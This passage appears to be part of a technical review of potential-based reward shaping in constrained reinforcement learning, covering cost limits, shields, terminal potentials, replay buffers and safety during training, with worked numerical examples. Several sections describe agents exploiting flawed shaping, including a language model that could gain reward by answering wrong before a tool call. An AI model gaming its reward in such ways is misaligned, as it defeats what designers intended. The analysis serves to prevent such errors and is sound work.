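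Suppose the agent in the two-route example also receives 0.1 times the entropy of its choice at S, where entropy measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the two routes. At λ ≈ 0.20, the short route is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the long route 0.81. The best policy then takes the short route with odds of e^(−1.1), or about 1 to 3, so p is 0.25, and no other policy ties with it. The entropy bonus depends only on the policy, so adding Φ still shifts the objective by a constant and the agent needs the same multiplier.

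The dual problem, which computes λ directly, gives the same answer. Tercan and Ozay write it as a linear program with a price for each unit of cost and a value W(s) for each state. In the notation used here, the program minimises E[W(s₀)] + λd, subject to

W(s) ≥ E[R − λC + γW(s′)]

for every state and action. If W and λ satisfy these inequalities for the original reward, then W − Φ and the same λ satisfy them for the shaped reward, by the same cancellation as in the Bellman equation. This step is also a derivation, not a theorem from their paper. In the two-route example, the solution has W(S) = 0.81 and λ = 0.09 before shaping, and W(S) = 0.31 and λ = 0.09 after it.

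An algorithm that learns the multiplier λ updates it using J_c − d, which contains no reward term. If the agent fully solved the problem at each λ, and broke ties the same way, λ would follow the same path with and without shaping. A half-trained agent may enter H more or less often because of the shaping bonuses, so the paths can differ even though the target stays the same.

### Shaping the cost

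Costs can be as sparse as rewards. If a robot receives a cost only when it reaches the ice, it learns slowly which earlier moves took it there. A designer might therefore add a potential-based term to the cost, using a second score Φ_c that estimates how much cost lies ahead. The added terms cancel as before, so J_c(π) becomes J_c(π) − E[Φ_c(s₀)] for every policy. To keep the same policies feasible, the designer must lower the limit by the same amount, from d to d − E[Φ_c(s₀)]. The new limit follows algebraically from the published shift.

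Suppose Φ_c is 0.3 at S and 0 everywhere else. Entering H now has a cost of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the step from S to A has a cost of −0.3. The expected total is

0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3.

If the designer leaves the limit at 0.25, the agent may take the hazard with probability 0.55, more than twice the intended risk. Its return rises from 0.8325 to 0.8595 and its measured cost equals the limit, so the problem would not be visible in the training curves. The correct limit is 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, which restores p = 0.25. A potential with the opposite sign, Φ_c(S) = −0.3, makes the unchanged limit too strict. The total is then p + 0.3, so no policy is feasible.

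If λ is fixed, shaping the cost doesn't change the best policy, because subtracting λ times the shaped cost from the reward is the same as subtracting λ times the original cost and adding −λΦ_c to the reward's potential. The error arises when the algorithm learns λ by comparing the shaped cost with an uncorrected limit. In the simple scheme from the first section, where the agent adopts the best policy for the current λ, each round on the short route now raises λ in proportion to 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, and each round on the long route lowers it in proportion to 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. These changes balance when the agent spends 55% of rounds on the short route. λ still hovers around 0.09, so you can't detect the error from its value.

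Shaped costs can also violate assumptions in the algorithm or its proof. Wachi and colleagues define costs between 0 and 1 and nonnegative limits, and they call the assumption of positive costs important for their theoretical analyses. The example has a negative step cost and, once corrected, a negative limit, so the designer would have to check that any result about the algorithm holds for negative costs and limits.

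### Which limits survive cost shaping

The correction works for expected totals because only the average start potential matters. Limits on individual runs need more care, because each run's total cost falls by the potential of its own start state. If there is only one start state, all totals fall by the same amount, and the designer can lower the limit to match. This works for a limit on every run and for limits on tail risk, such as a cap on the average cost of the worst 5% of runs.

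One corrected limit no longer works when start states have different potentials. Suppose half the runs begin where Φ_c is 0.6 and half where it is 0, and the designer wants few runs to have a total cost above 0.5. Lowering this limit by the average potential, 0.3, gives 0.2. A run from the high-potential start with a true cost of 0.7 then has a shaped cost of 0.1 and wrongly passes. A run from the other start with a true cost of 0.3 has a shaped cost of 0.3 and wrongly counts as a violation. The designer can avoid both errors by giving all start states the same Φ_c, or by adding Φ_c(s₀) back to each run's total before applying the original limit.

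The guarantee does not hold for limits on the cost of each step. If the limit is 0.8, the agent can't enter H, which has a cost of 1. Shaping with Φ_c(S) = 0.3 lowers that cost to 0.7, so the agent can now enter H without exceeding the limit. The only general fix is to adjust the limit on every transition by exactly the amount that shaping added to its cost, which undoes the shaping.

| What the rule limits | Shaping the reward | Shaping the cost |
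|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | Safe | Safe if the limit falls by the average start potential |
| Total cost of every run | Safe | Safe if the limit falls by each run's own start potential |
| Tail risk of the total cost | Safe | Safe with one start state, or with each start potential added back |
| Cost of each step | Safe | Not safe |

All the entries are derivations from the telescoping sum, and they assume that no potential is left over when a run ends.

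Costs and rewards can also have different discount factors, which Wachi and colleagues write as γ_c and γ_r. The guarantee still holds if the shaping bonus uses γ_r, because the derivation does not depend on how the costs add up. The derivation also covers the more complicated policies that unequal discounts can require. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* attributes to Feinberg and Shwartz the result that there is an optimal policy that may randomise and vary with time up to a certain step, and after that always takes the same action in a given state.

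However, when the reward and cost have different discount factors, R − λC is no longer an ordinary reward, because no single discount factor fits both parts. The 1999 theorem then does not apply to the penalised problem, although the shift in J_r still holds. The learner has to estimate the values of the reward and the cost separately.

A bonus on the cost must use the cost's own discount factor, γ_c. Suppose the cost is not discounted, so γ_c = 1, but the designer mistakenly uses the reward's factor of 0.9, with Φ_c(S) = 0.3, Φ_c(H) = 1 and 0 elsewhere. The short route then adds costs of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and −1, for a total of −0.4, while the long route adds a total of −0.3. The shaped cost is 0.9p − 0.3, so even with the limit corrected to −0.05, the agent may take the short route with probability 0.278 instead of 0.25. The error is small here because the route is short, but on a long run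 such discrepancies can build up with each step.

### Shields and rules with memory

Hard constraints are easier to handle in that the 1999 theorem applies directly if a shield decides from the current state alone and doesn't change during training. A shield that blocks actions gives the agent an MDP with fewer actions in some states. If the shield replaces actions instead, the MDP has different transition probabilities, and the theorem holds for any transition probabilities. The designer can choose Φ before deciding what the shield will block.

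Suppose a shield blocks the short route in the three-action example. If the potential replaces the 0.35 bonus, the long route has a return of 0.31 and the third action has a return of 0. The difference matches the true gap of 0.31, so the agent takes the long route.

The designer must compute the bonus from the state the agent actually reaches. Suppose the shield replaces "short" with "long", but the designer has stored a bonus of 0.22 for choosing "short" in S, computed for the step to H. The correct bonus for the step to A is 0.04. An agent that requests the short route receives 0.31 + 0.18 = 0.49, while one that requests the long route receives 0.31, although both travel through A. The agent therefore learns to request the forbidden action every time and stays safe only while the shield is in place.

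Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a related result about inferring rewards from an expert's behaviour. When the reward depends only on the state and action, an inferred reward carries over to new transition probabilities and constraints only if it matches the true reward up to a constant, so an unknown potential term prevents the transfer.

A shield can break the guarantee when γ = 1, because the theorem then requires every policy to reach an absorbing state. A shield may block every way forward from some state but still let the agent wait there. An agent that waits forever collects a total bonus of Φ(waiting state) − Φ(s₀), instead of the usual −Φ(s₀). If that state has a high potential, waiting can earn a higher shaped return than finishing the task.

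Some rules depend on how the agent reached a state. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, gives the example of a wheeled robot with a faulty motor drive that must not turn right twice in a row. In Chen's grid version, the agent may not move right twice in a row, so whether it may move right from a given cell depends on its last move. A safety automaton with two states, "last move was right" and "last move was not right", can track this rule.

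The designer can then treat each pair of cell s and automaton state q as a single state. These pairs form an ordinary MDP, so the theorem applies with potentials Φ(s, q). Suppose the goal is one cell to the right. If the agent's last move was not right, it can reach the goal in one step. Otherwise it needs three, for example up, right and down. A potential based on distance should therefore be −1 for the agent's cell in the first case and −3 in the second. A potential that depends only on the cell would still preserve the best policy, since it is a special case of Φ(s, q), but it would guide the agent poorly on some visits.

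The agent also has to observe q. The bonuses cancel along each run either way, but if the agent sees only its cell, the same action there is sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked, so Q(s, a) has no single correct value. *RECREG* (2026) tests potential-based shaping together with a shield for rules of this kind, which an automaton can track.

Chen asks when an agent can obey the rule throughout training and still learn the optimal policy of the unrestricted problem. This goes beyond the shaping guarantee, which is only that the shielded problem has the same optimal policy with and without the bonus. A supervisor that blocks an action on some visits but permits it on others may let the agent eventually try every action in every state. Chen gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a supervisor to preserve the unrestricted optimum, but checking it requires a known, deterministic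 environment.

### Reward and cost as separate objectives

Mannion and colleagues' result comes from multi-objective learning, where an agent receives several rewards at once, with no limit set on any of them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy improves one objective without worsening another, and the values of all such policies form the Pareto front. A CMDP fits this setting if its objectives are the reward and the negative of the cost.

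The same policies provably stay Pareto optimal when the designer gives each objective its own potential, because each objective's value falls by the same constant for every policy. The result also holds for a single potential added to a combination of the objectives, and for tasks of fixed length if the final potential is zero.

Their theorem holds without correcting the limit, because Pareto optimality compares policies only with each other. For the same reason, the theorem cannot guarantee that an agent stays within a limit. In the two-route example, every value of p is Pareto optimal because taking the short route more often raises both reward and cost. An agent that moves from p = 0.25 to p = 0.55 because of an uncorrected limit therefore stays on the Pareto front throughout.

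Mannion and colleagues first experimented with Deep Sea Treasure, a grid game in which a submarine looks for one of ten treasures. Each move takes one unit of time, and the more valuable treasures are farther away. They trained Q-learners on 100 weightings of time and treasure, and repeated everything 30 times. They compared no shaping, a good potential that led the submarine along the front, and a deliberately poor one that drew it toward the upper right corner, away from all the treasures.

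They measured progress by hypervolume, the area that the learned policies dominate on a plot of time against treasure. In a version of the task with a convex front, the good potential sped up learning and the poor one slowed it down, but all three agents found all ten Pareto-optimal policies. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping Preserves Pareto Optimal Policies* (2017) reports that they had done so after 1,200 of the 3,000 episodes.

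In the original version, all three agents ended with only two of the ten policies. One takes a treasure worth 1 in a single move, and the other takes a treasure worth 124 in 19 moves. The agents missed the rest because weighted sums miss policies in the concave parts of a Pareto front, and shaping did not fix this. The good potential led the agent to some of the missing policies during training, but the agent had dropped them by the end.

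The best policy in this game also depends on whether the limit applies to the average or to every run. If the limit were 10 moves on average, a policy that picked one of those two treasures at random with equal probability would meet it and collect 62.5 on average. If every run had to finish within 10 moves, the best choice would be a treasure worth 16, nine moves away, but no weighted sum of time and treasure ranks it first. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy in both cases, but a learner that relies on weighted sums can't find the second one, with or without shaping.

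Later work has applied reward shaping with several objectives to simulated robots. *PRISM* (2026) reports hypervolume gains of more than 100% over a sparse-reward baseline, but the method also pushes policies toward mirror symmetry, so shaping may account for only part of the gains.

Mannion and colleagues also tested shaping with several learners at once. Nine agents each set the output of a power generator, and a tenth generator made up any shortfall. The aim was to meet demand with low fuel cost and low emissions. Each generator could change its output only by a limited amount from one hour to the next, and the agents could not choose actions that would break this limit. The limit depends on the generator's previous output, which was part of each agent's state and was also used in the potentials.

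The potentials tested favoured high output, low output, or a mixture across the generators. The table shows the results of continuous operation, totalled over the last 240,000 simulated hours and averaged over 30 runs.

| Potential | Fuel cost (billion dollars) | Emissions (billion lb) |
|---|---|---|
| High output | 27.5 | 3.89 |
| Mixed | 28.0 | 3.82 |
| None | 28.2 | 4.06 |
| Low output | 29.6 | 5.68 |

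Emissions were 40% higher with the low-output potential than without shaping. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the Pareto front is the same in every row. Agents that learn together adapt to one another and can settle into different equilibria, and shaping can change which one they reach. Each agent also saw only the change in demand and its own generator's previous output, so limited information may have contributed to the differences.

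The tenth generator had its own limits, which Mannion and colleagues enforced only through a fixed penalty. They report fuel cost and emissions but not how often the system broke those limits, so the experiment does not show whether shaping made violations more or less common.

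## What breaks the guarantee in real training runs?

Policy invariance depends on the shaping bonuses along a run cancelling until only −Φ(s₀) remains. A training program can break this cancellation in several ways, most of which raise no error, and the agent then learns a slightly different task. If the safety penalty is barely large enough to keep the agent out of a hazard, that difference can lead the agent to enter it.

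In the two-route example, a fixed penalty of 0.1 for entering H gives the short route a return of 0.80 and the long route 0.81. Shaping with the potential used earlier (0.5 at S, 0.8 at H, 0.6 at A, 0.8 at B and 0 at G) lowers both returns by 0.5, to 0.30 and 0.31.

### How a run ends

The agent gains a state's potential when it enters the state and gives it back on the next step. An episode's last state has no next step, so its potential must be zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Otherwise γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays in the return, and the agent can change it by choosing where and when to finish.

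Setting Φ(G) = 1, on the grounds that G is the most promising state, makes the agent switch to the hazardous short route. The potential at G adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the return on the short route but only 0.9³ = 0.729 on the long one, which reaches G a step later and so loses more to discounting. The shaped returns become 0.80 − 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.11 for the short route and 0.81 − 0.5 + 0.729 = 1.039 for the long one.

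Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that a non-zero terminal potential changes the solution the learner converges to. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at the last step, regardless of that state's usual potential. If the potential is learned, the code has to enforce this rule, because nothing else makes a neural network output exactly zero there.

The potential should also be zero when a run ends on a violation. Suppose entering H is a crash that ends the run with no reward or penalty, and Φ(H) = 1 because H is one step from the goal. If the program keeps that potential, crashing is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, more than the 0.31 for the long route. With a zero potential, crashing is worth −0.5. A negative potential at the crash state would act as an ordinary penalty, so a designer who wants that deterrent should put it in the reward or the cost.

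*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) works out a side effect of the zero rule in grid tasks with lava. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava raises the potential from −0.5 to 0 and earns a bonus of 0.5, while the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12. The discounted bonuses add up to the same total either way, so the best policy still avoids the lava and collects the task reward. But a half-trained agent may respond to the larger bonus first.

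Time limits are harder to handle because the last state is an ordinary state. Suppose runs stop after two steps and the penalty for H is 0.3. The short route is worth 0.6, and the long route is worth 0 because it has only reached B. If the program computes the last bonus as usual, the agent keeps 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648 for being in B. The shaped return is then 0.10 for the short route and 0.148 for the long one, so the agent learns to go to B and never reaches G.

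The right fix depends on why episodes have a time limit. If the deadline is part of the task, the potential should be zero at the last step, and the agent should be able to observe how much time is left so that it can predict the deductions. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the learner should bootstrap by adding its estimate of future value from the last state. In the shaped problem that estimate is V(s) − Φ(s), so the leftover potential cancels. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, which leaves at most about 4% of the largest potential. With a limit of 20 steps, that bound would be about 82%.

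Some researchers break the zero rule on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks with a reward only at the goal. Under the zero rule, all runs that miss the goal have the same return, so a near miss scores no better than a run in the wrong direction. The paper keeps non-zero terminal potentials to speed up learning, even though this may change the best policy. This is risky with a fixed safety penalty, since a small error was enough to change the route in the example above.

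### When the potential changes during training

Designers often revise Φ as training goes on, for instance by using the agent's latest value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the guarantee can survive this if the bonus is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

where Φₖ is the version in force when the agent leaves s and Φₖ₊₁ is the version in force when it arrives in s′. The arrival version at one step is the departure version at the next, so the agent gives back exactly what it received. The total is then −Φ₀(s₀), provided that the potentials stay bounded and the terminal potential is fixed, normally at zero.

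Suppose the designer raises Φ(H) from 0.8 to 1 while the agent is on its way there. Entering H gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 and leaving it gives −1, for a discounted total of 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. If the program uses the old value of Φ(H) when the agent leaves, the total is 0.4 − 0.72 = −0.32. The short route is then worth 0.48 and the long one 0.31, so the agent enters H.

This mistake is easy to make with a replay buffer, a store of past steps on which the learner trains repeatedly. Bahrpeyma describes a program that recomputes an old step's arrival term with the newest potential but keeps the departure term as first recorded. The terms no longer match, so Devlin and Kudenko's theorem does not apply.

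Leaving stored bonuses unchanged doesn't solve the problem either, because a Q-learner combines steps from different runs. The buffer may hold a step from S to H recorded after the revision, with a bonus of 0.4, and a step from H to G recorded before it, with a shaped reward of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The learner then estimates the short route at 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.48, the same wrong value as before, even though each bonus was correct when the program stored it.

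It is safer to store only the states and the task reward, and to compute both potential terms with the current Φ each time the learner uses a step. Bahrpeyma notes that the learner then faces an ordinary potential-based problem at any moment, but that the problem changes with every revision of Φ. With a table of Q values, the program can compensate by adding the old potential minus the new one to every estimate. A neural network has to relearn the difference, so it makes sense to freeze Φ well before training ends.

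Bahrpeyma also warns against claiming too much when Φ depends on the learner. If Φ follows a fixed schedule, adding time to the state restores an ordinary MDP. If Φ depends on value estimates or the contents of the buffer, the theorem applies only to a much larger process that includes the learner, so it doesn't guarantee invariance in the original MDP. Constrained learners are especially likely to have this problem, because a potential that tracks the value of R − λC has to change whenever λ does.

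### When the discount factors differ

The shaping bonus has to use the learner's discount factor. If the designer writes the bonus as plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the learner discounts by γ, each step adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) that later steps don't cancel.

The sign of Φ determines whether the plain-progress bonus rewards the agent for lingering (positive) or penalizes it for every extra step (negative). Suppose the designer of the two-route example subtracts 1 from every potential except that of G, which makes them negative, as distance-based potentials usually are. The bonus then adds 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02 to the short route and −0.04 − 0.018 = −0.058 to the long route. With the usual shift, now +0.5, the shaped returns are 1.28 and 1.252. The long route, previously ahead by 0.01, is now behind by 0.028, so the agent takes the hazardous short route.

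The reverse mismatch occurs when the bonus is correct but someone judges the agent by undiscounted totals, which training charts often show. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks, each step spent at the start earns a bonus of 0.01, so an agent that stands still for all 324 steps collects 3.24. A run that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 1.1 in bonuses and 0.94 in task reward, or about 2 in total. The learner's discounted objective ranks these runs correctly, but a designer who picks the saved policy with the highest undiscounted shaped return would choose the one that never moves.

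### When the program clips or rescales rewards

Training programs often clip rewards to a fixed range to keep updates stable. Clipping breaks the cancellation if it shrinks a bonus and the matching penalty by different amounts. For example, the earlier potential with A misjudged gives a bonus of 4 for entering A and a penalty of 4.28 for leaving it. If the program clips every shaped reward to between −1 and 1, the long route is worth 1 − 0.9 + 0.162 = 0.262. The short route is still worth 0.30, because none of its rewards is large enough to clip, so the agent switches to it.

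Clipping rewards can change the best policy even without shaping. In its experiments on an Atari game, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* divides all game rewards by 1,000 instead of clipping them, because clipping would make a reward of 1,000 look the same to the agent as one of 2,000.

Dividing every reward and penalty by the same constant is safe, but many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of how much rewards or returns vary. If the program subtracts the penalty after this division, the penalty's size relative to the reward changes. With a divisor of σ, the short route scores 0.09/σ more than the long route before the penalty, so a penalty of 0.1 keeps the agent on the long route only if σ is above 0.9. The shaping bonuses also affect σ, so a new potential can change which route the agent prefers even though its bonuses cancel.

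A cost limit is more robust here, as in the first section, because a learned multiplier adjusts to the new reward scale. This holds only if the program leaves the cost unscaled or rescales the limit by the same factor as the cost. Otherwise, the agent is trained to meet a different limit from the intended one.

### Turning advice into a potential

People often find it easier to advise on actions ("go right or down") than to score states. Harutyunyan and colleagues' 2015 method turns any such advice into a potential. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, explain the method and the flaw they found in it.

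The method learns a potential Φ(s, a) over states and actions while the agent learns the task. It treats Φ as a value function whose reward is minus the advice, so after training

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average. Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a). The shaping bonus therefore ends up equal to the advice, although it has the form of a potential difference.

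Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the only bias left in the Q values is the initial potential Φ₀, which they set to zero. But an agent choosing an action at time t collects only the bonuses from then on, and those add up to −Φₜ(s, a). Once training has changed Φ, this amount differs between actions, so the best action can change. The agent then maximises the task reward plus the advice, which potentials were supposed to prevent. Advice of 0.1 for each step closer to G would therefore send the agent into the hazard, as the plain bonus did in the first section.

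The original tests did not reveal this because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues repeated them on a 20 × 20 grid and a pole-balancing task and also found faster learning. They then corrected the method by adding the current Φ back when the agent chooses its action. The agent recovered the right policy but no longer learned faster from good advice, because adding Φ back removes the advice's influence on its choice of action.

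Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), directly biases the agent's choice of action toward the advice early in training, then gradually reduces the bias to zero. The guarantee holds only if the agent then trains long enough without the advice to unlearn anything bad. It doesn't cover the policies the agent uses before then.

### Paying novelty bonuses and taking them back

Novelty bonuses also lack the potential-based form. The PBIM method from *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* adds each bonus as it arises and subtracts the accumulated total on the last step. In a run of N steps, the last reward is discounted by γ^(N−1), so PBIM divides the total by that factor to make the bonuses cancel exactly.

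Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus the agent has received. One version subtracts each bonus D steps after adding it, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 0 the agent gets no bonus, and with D as long as the episode, GRM is the same as potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM).

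*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* introduces ADOPS, which lets the agent keep some of the bonus. The learner estimates task value and bonus value separately. If an action is worse than the current policy on task reward alone, ADOPS lowers its bonus just enough to keep it worse overall. If the action is at least as good as the current policy, ADOPS raises its bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good. ADOPS leaves bonuses that need no adjustment unchanged.

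In the two-route example, the agent takes the long route, worth 0.81 with the penalty in place, over the short route, worth 0.80. A novelty bonus of 0.05 for entering H would raise the short route to 0.85. ADOPS cuts the bonus to slightly under 0.01, which keeps the short route just below 0.81. But if the learner overestimates the short route's task value at 0.82, ADOPS leaves the full bonus in place. The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training settles only on policies that no single change of action would improve.

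The paper compared these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are so rare that agents usually need a novelty bonus to find any. The bonus was random network distillation (RND), which gives the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, identified by a neural network's poor predictions there. RND by itself can change which policy is best. In this game, it leads agents to seek out danger, a behavior researchers call "dancing with skulls".

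| Method | Runs | Result on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | 1 per version | Never scored |
| GRM, D = 1 | 10 per version | Worse than RND alone (p = 0.009 and 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Good at first, then fell sharply; final difference from RND not quite significant (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher average than RND alone; significantly better than PIES |
| ADOPS with gradual correction | 20 | Best overall; significantly better than RND alone (p = 0.038) |

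PBIM failed because of its final subtraction. Runs lasted up to 4,500 steps with γ = 0.99, so dividing by γ^(N−1) could multiply the total by more than 10¹⁹. After a few such penalties, the agent chose to stand still at every step. The method had worked in small environments where the longest run was 640 steps. PIES's performance fell as training approached the halfway point, where its bonus reached zero, and never recovered.

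The best version of ADOPS phases in its correction during training because early value estimates are poor. The evidence that it outperforms RND comes from one game, with a p-value of 0.038 among several comparisons, so this result is less certain than PBIM's failure. The experiment does show that a method can preserve the best policy in theory and still prevent the agent from learning it.

### Which corrections carry over to a cost limit

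None of these tests of PIES, PBIM, GRM and ADOPS had a separate cost or a limit on it. In theory, when PBIM or GRM takes back every bonus in full, the discounted bonuses on each run total zero, so every policy keeps its original J_r and the best feasible policy stays the same. PIES also leaves the best feasible policy unchanged once its bias is zero, because the agent is then solving the original constrained problem.

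The guarantee for ADOPS is weaker because its theorem covers only the optimal policies of the unconstrained task. In the three-action example, the ideal form of ADOPS, which uses the optimal values, would not change the third action's bonus because the short route still scores higher. Under the cost limit, the agent would then prefer the third action to the long route and lose return, as in the previous section. The practical form compares actions with the current policy and might correct this, but nobody has proved that it does.

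### Guarantees and analogies in recent papers

Papers on language models now cite the 1999 theorem for rewards that only resemble potential-based shaping, and careful authors state how their rewards differ from it. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or zoom them. It has the model answer before and after the tool call, scores each answer 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and rewards the second score minus the first. If Φ is the score of the current answer, this reward is Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), the potential-based form with γ = 1.

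Feng and colleagues restate the theorem but call their use of it a "soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". One reason is that the interim answer only approximates the value of a state. The other is that the training algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to each question and rescales each answer's reward by the group's mean and standard deviation.

The theorem can't justify this reward. A complete set of potential-based bonuses would add the same constant to every answer in a group, and GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group mean. This reward has an effect because Φ(s₂) is never subtracted at the end. A run that goes from wrong to right earns 2, while one that is right both times earns 0, so the model could in principle gain by getting its first answer wrong. The reward's small weight, 0.15 against 1 for the final answer, limits this incentive. The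 method averaged 68.1% accuracy on twelve benchmarks, 4.4 points above the best comparable agent. This is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't test whether the reward preserves the optimal policy.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for agents in grid worlds and revise them after short trial runs. They point out that these rewards omit the discount correction and may penalise the agent for standing still, so the theorem behind the guarantee doesn't apply. On a task with a key and a door, revised rewards raised the success rate from 2.3% to 97.6%. On a task with lava, the success rate was 64.4% without shaping, 38.2% with the model's first attempt and 54.4% after revision. The lava results varied widely between the ten runs of each kind, but showed no sign that the extra rewards helped.

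### A checklist

- Set Φ to zero at every true end of a run, including crashes and violations. At a time limit that isn't part of the task, bootstrap instead.
- Use the learner's own γ in the bonus, and the same version of Φ for entering a state as for leaving it.
- With a replay buffer, recompute both terms together, and freeze Φ before training ends.
- Don't clip shaped rewards. If the program rescales the reward, apply the same factor to any fixed penalty.
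- Record the unshaped reward and the cost separately, and choose the final policy on those.
- For a sample of complete runs, subtract the task reward from what the learner received, add up the discounted remainder and compare it with −Φ(s₀). This one test catches non-zero terminal potentials, wrong discounts and clipping, though not a buffer that mixes versions of Φ across runs.

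## Does shaping keep the agent safe while it learns?

Shaping does not keep the agent safe while it learns. The 1999 theorem shows that shaping preserves the optimal policies, but an agent that is still learning doesn't yet follow one. Two potentials can lead to the same final policy but take the agent through very different states during training. To rule out violations in that period, the designer has to restrict the agent's actions from the first step, which shaping doesn't do.

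### How a potential can draw a beginner into the hazard

In the two-route example, the potential used so far gives a bonus of 0.22 for stepping from S to H and 0.04 for stepping from S to A. An agent that knows nothing about later steps can compare only these bonuses, so it prefers the hazard, H. The deduction that cancels the 0.22 comes when the agent leaves H, too late to stop it from entering.

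A penalty for entering H may not prevent this. Suppose the penalty is 0.1, so the long route is worth 0.81 and the short route 0.80. After trying each route once, the simple learner from the first section estimates 0.22 − 0.1 = 0.12 for the short route and 0.04 for the long one. It therefore prefers the short route, and a second trip raises that estimate to its correct shaped value of 0.30. The learner has to take the long route twice more before that estimate reaches its correct value of 0.31. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, it takes the long route on only one run in 20. Those two trips therefore take 40 runs on average, and 38 of the 40 go through H.

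Without shaping, the same learner has estimates of −0.1 and 0 after one trip along each route, so it then takes the long route. Shaping doesn't change the best policy here, but it makes the agent enter the hazard far more often during training.

The designer can fix this by lowering Φ(H) from 0.8 to 0.3. The bonus for entering H becomes 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.23, and the deduction for leaving it shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3. The discounted total is −0.23 − 0.27 = −0.5, as before, so the optimum doesn't change. After one trip along each route, the estimates are −0.33 for the short route and 0.04 for the long one. Two more trips along the long route bring its estimate to 0.31. There is still about a 10% chance that a random choice sends the agent into H during those two runs and temporarily gives it the wrong preference.

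Bonuses for different steps out of the same state differ only in the term γΦ(s′), so an untrained agent favours the neighbouring state with the highest potential. A hazard should therefore have a lower potential than the safe states next to it. A potential based on distance to the goal often gives the hazard a higher one, because the hazard may lie on the shortest path. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava tasks had this problem.

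A low potential deters the agent only temporarily. If H had no penalty and no cost limit, the agent would eventually take the short route every time, whatever the value of Φ(H).

Some experimental evidence suggests that extra rewards can encourage risk-taking. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents on six grid tasks in which the agents saw only part of their surroundings and rarely received a reward. A denser reward helped them learn faster over the first 1,000 episodes but could lower their final performance, and it seemed to encourage risky exploration in agents without a shield. A potential-based bonus wouldn't change the best policy, so either the extra reward had another form or the agents hadn't finished learning. The comparison measured reward, so it is only indirect evidence about violations.

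### Violations per run and violations in total

Faster learning can still reduce the total number of violations. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 runs without shaping and breaks a rule on 10% of them, for 100 violations. With shaping, it needs only 400 runs. If the violation rate stays at 10%, the total falls to 40. If the rate rises to 25%, the total is 100 again, and at 30% it is 120. Because shaping shortens training by a factor of 2.5 in this example, it reduces the total only if the violation rate rises by less than that factor.

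The violation rate at the end of training can hide earlier violations. An agent that breaks a rule on 30% of its first 400 runs and on 1% of later ones looks very safe by the end, even though it broke the rule about 120 times in those first 400 runs. Judging how safe a method is during training requires the cumulative number of violations.

Even a low violation rate falls well short of safety in the strictest sense, which requires that no forbidden event ever happens. An agent with a violation rate of 0.1% per run has about a one-in-three chance of at least one violation in 400 runs. According to *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, a survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), writing the safety rule into the reward produces agents that minimise the risk of violations after training, but safety during training also requires restricting exploration.

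### How to build a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) set out the standard construction in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after each switch. The agent has to learn how to save energy because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, but the designer already knows enough about the flows to keep the tank safe.

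The construction starts with two finite-state machines: a safety automaton for the rule and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of how the environment can respond to each action. The abstraction can leave out rewards, exact probabilities and anything else that doesn't affect safety. But it must include every possible behaviour of the real environment that matters for the rule, such as the tank filling at 2 litres per second with no outflow.

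The next step combines the two machines into a game. Each turn, the environment picks any observation the abstraction allows, then the controller picks an action. The controller loses if it ever breaks the rule. An algorithm first marks the states where the rule is already broken as lost. It then marks any state where the environment can pick an observation after which every action leads to a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. From the remaining states, the controller can stay safe forever, whatever observations the environment picks. The shield permits exactly the actions that lead to one of these states.

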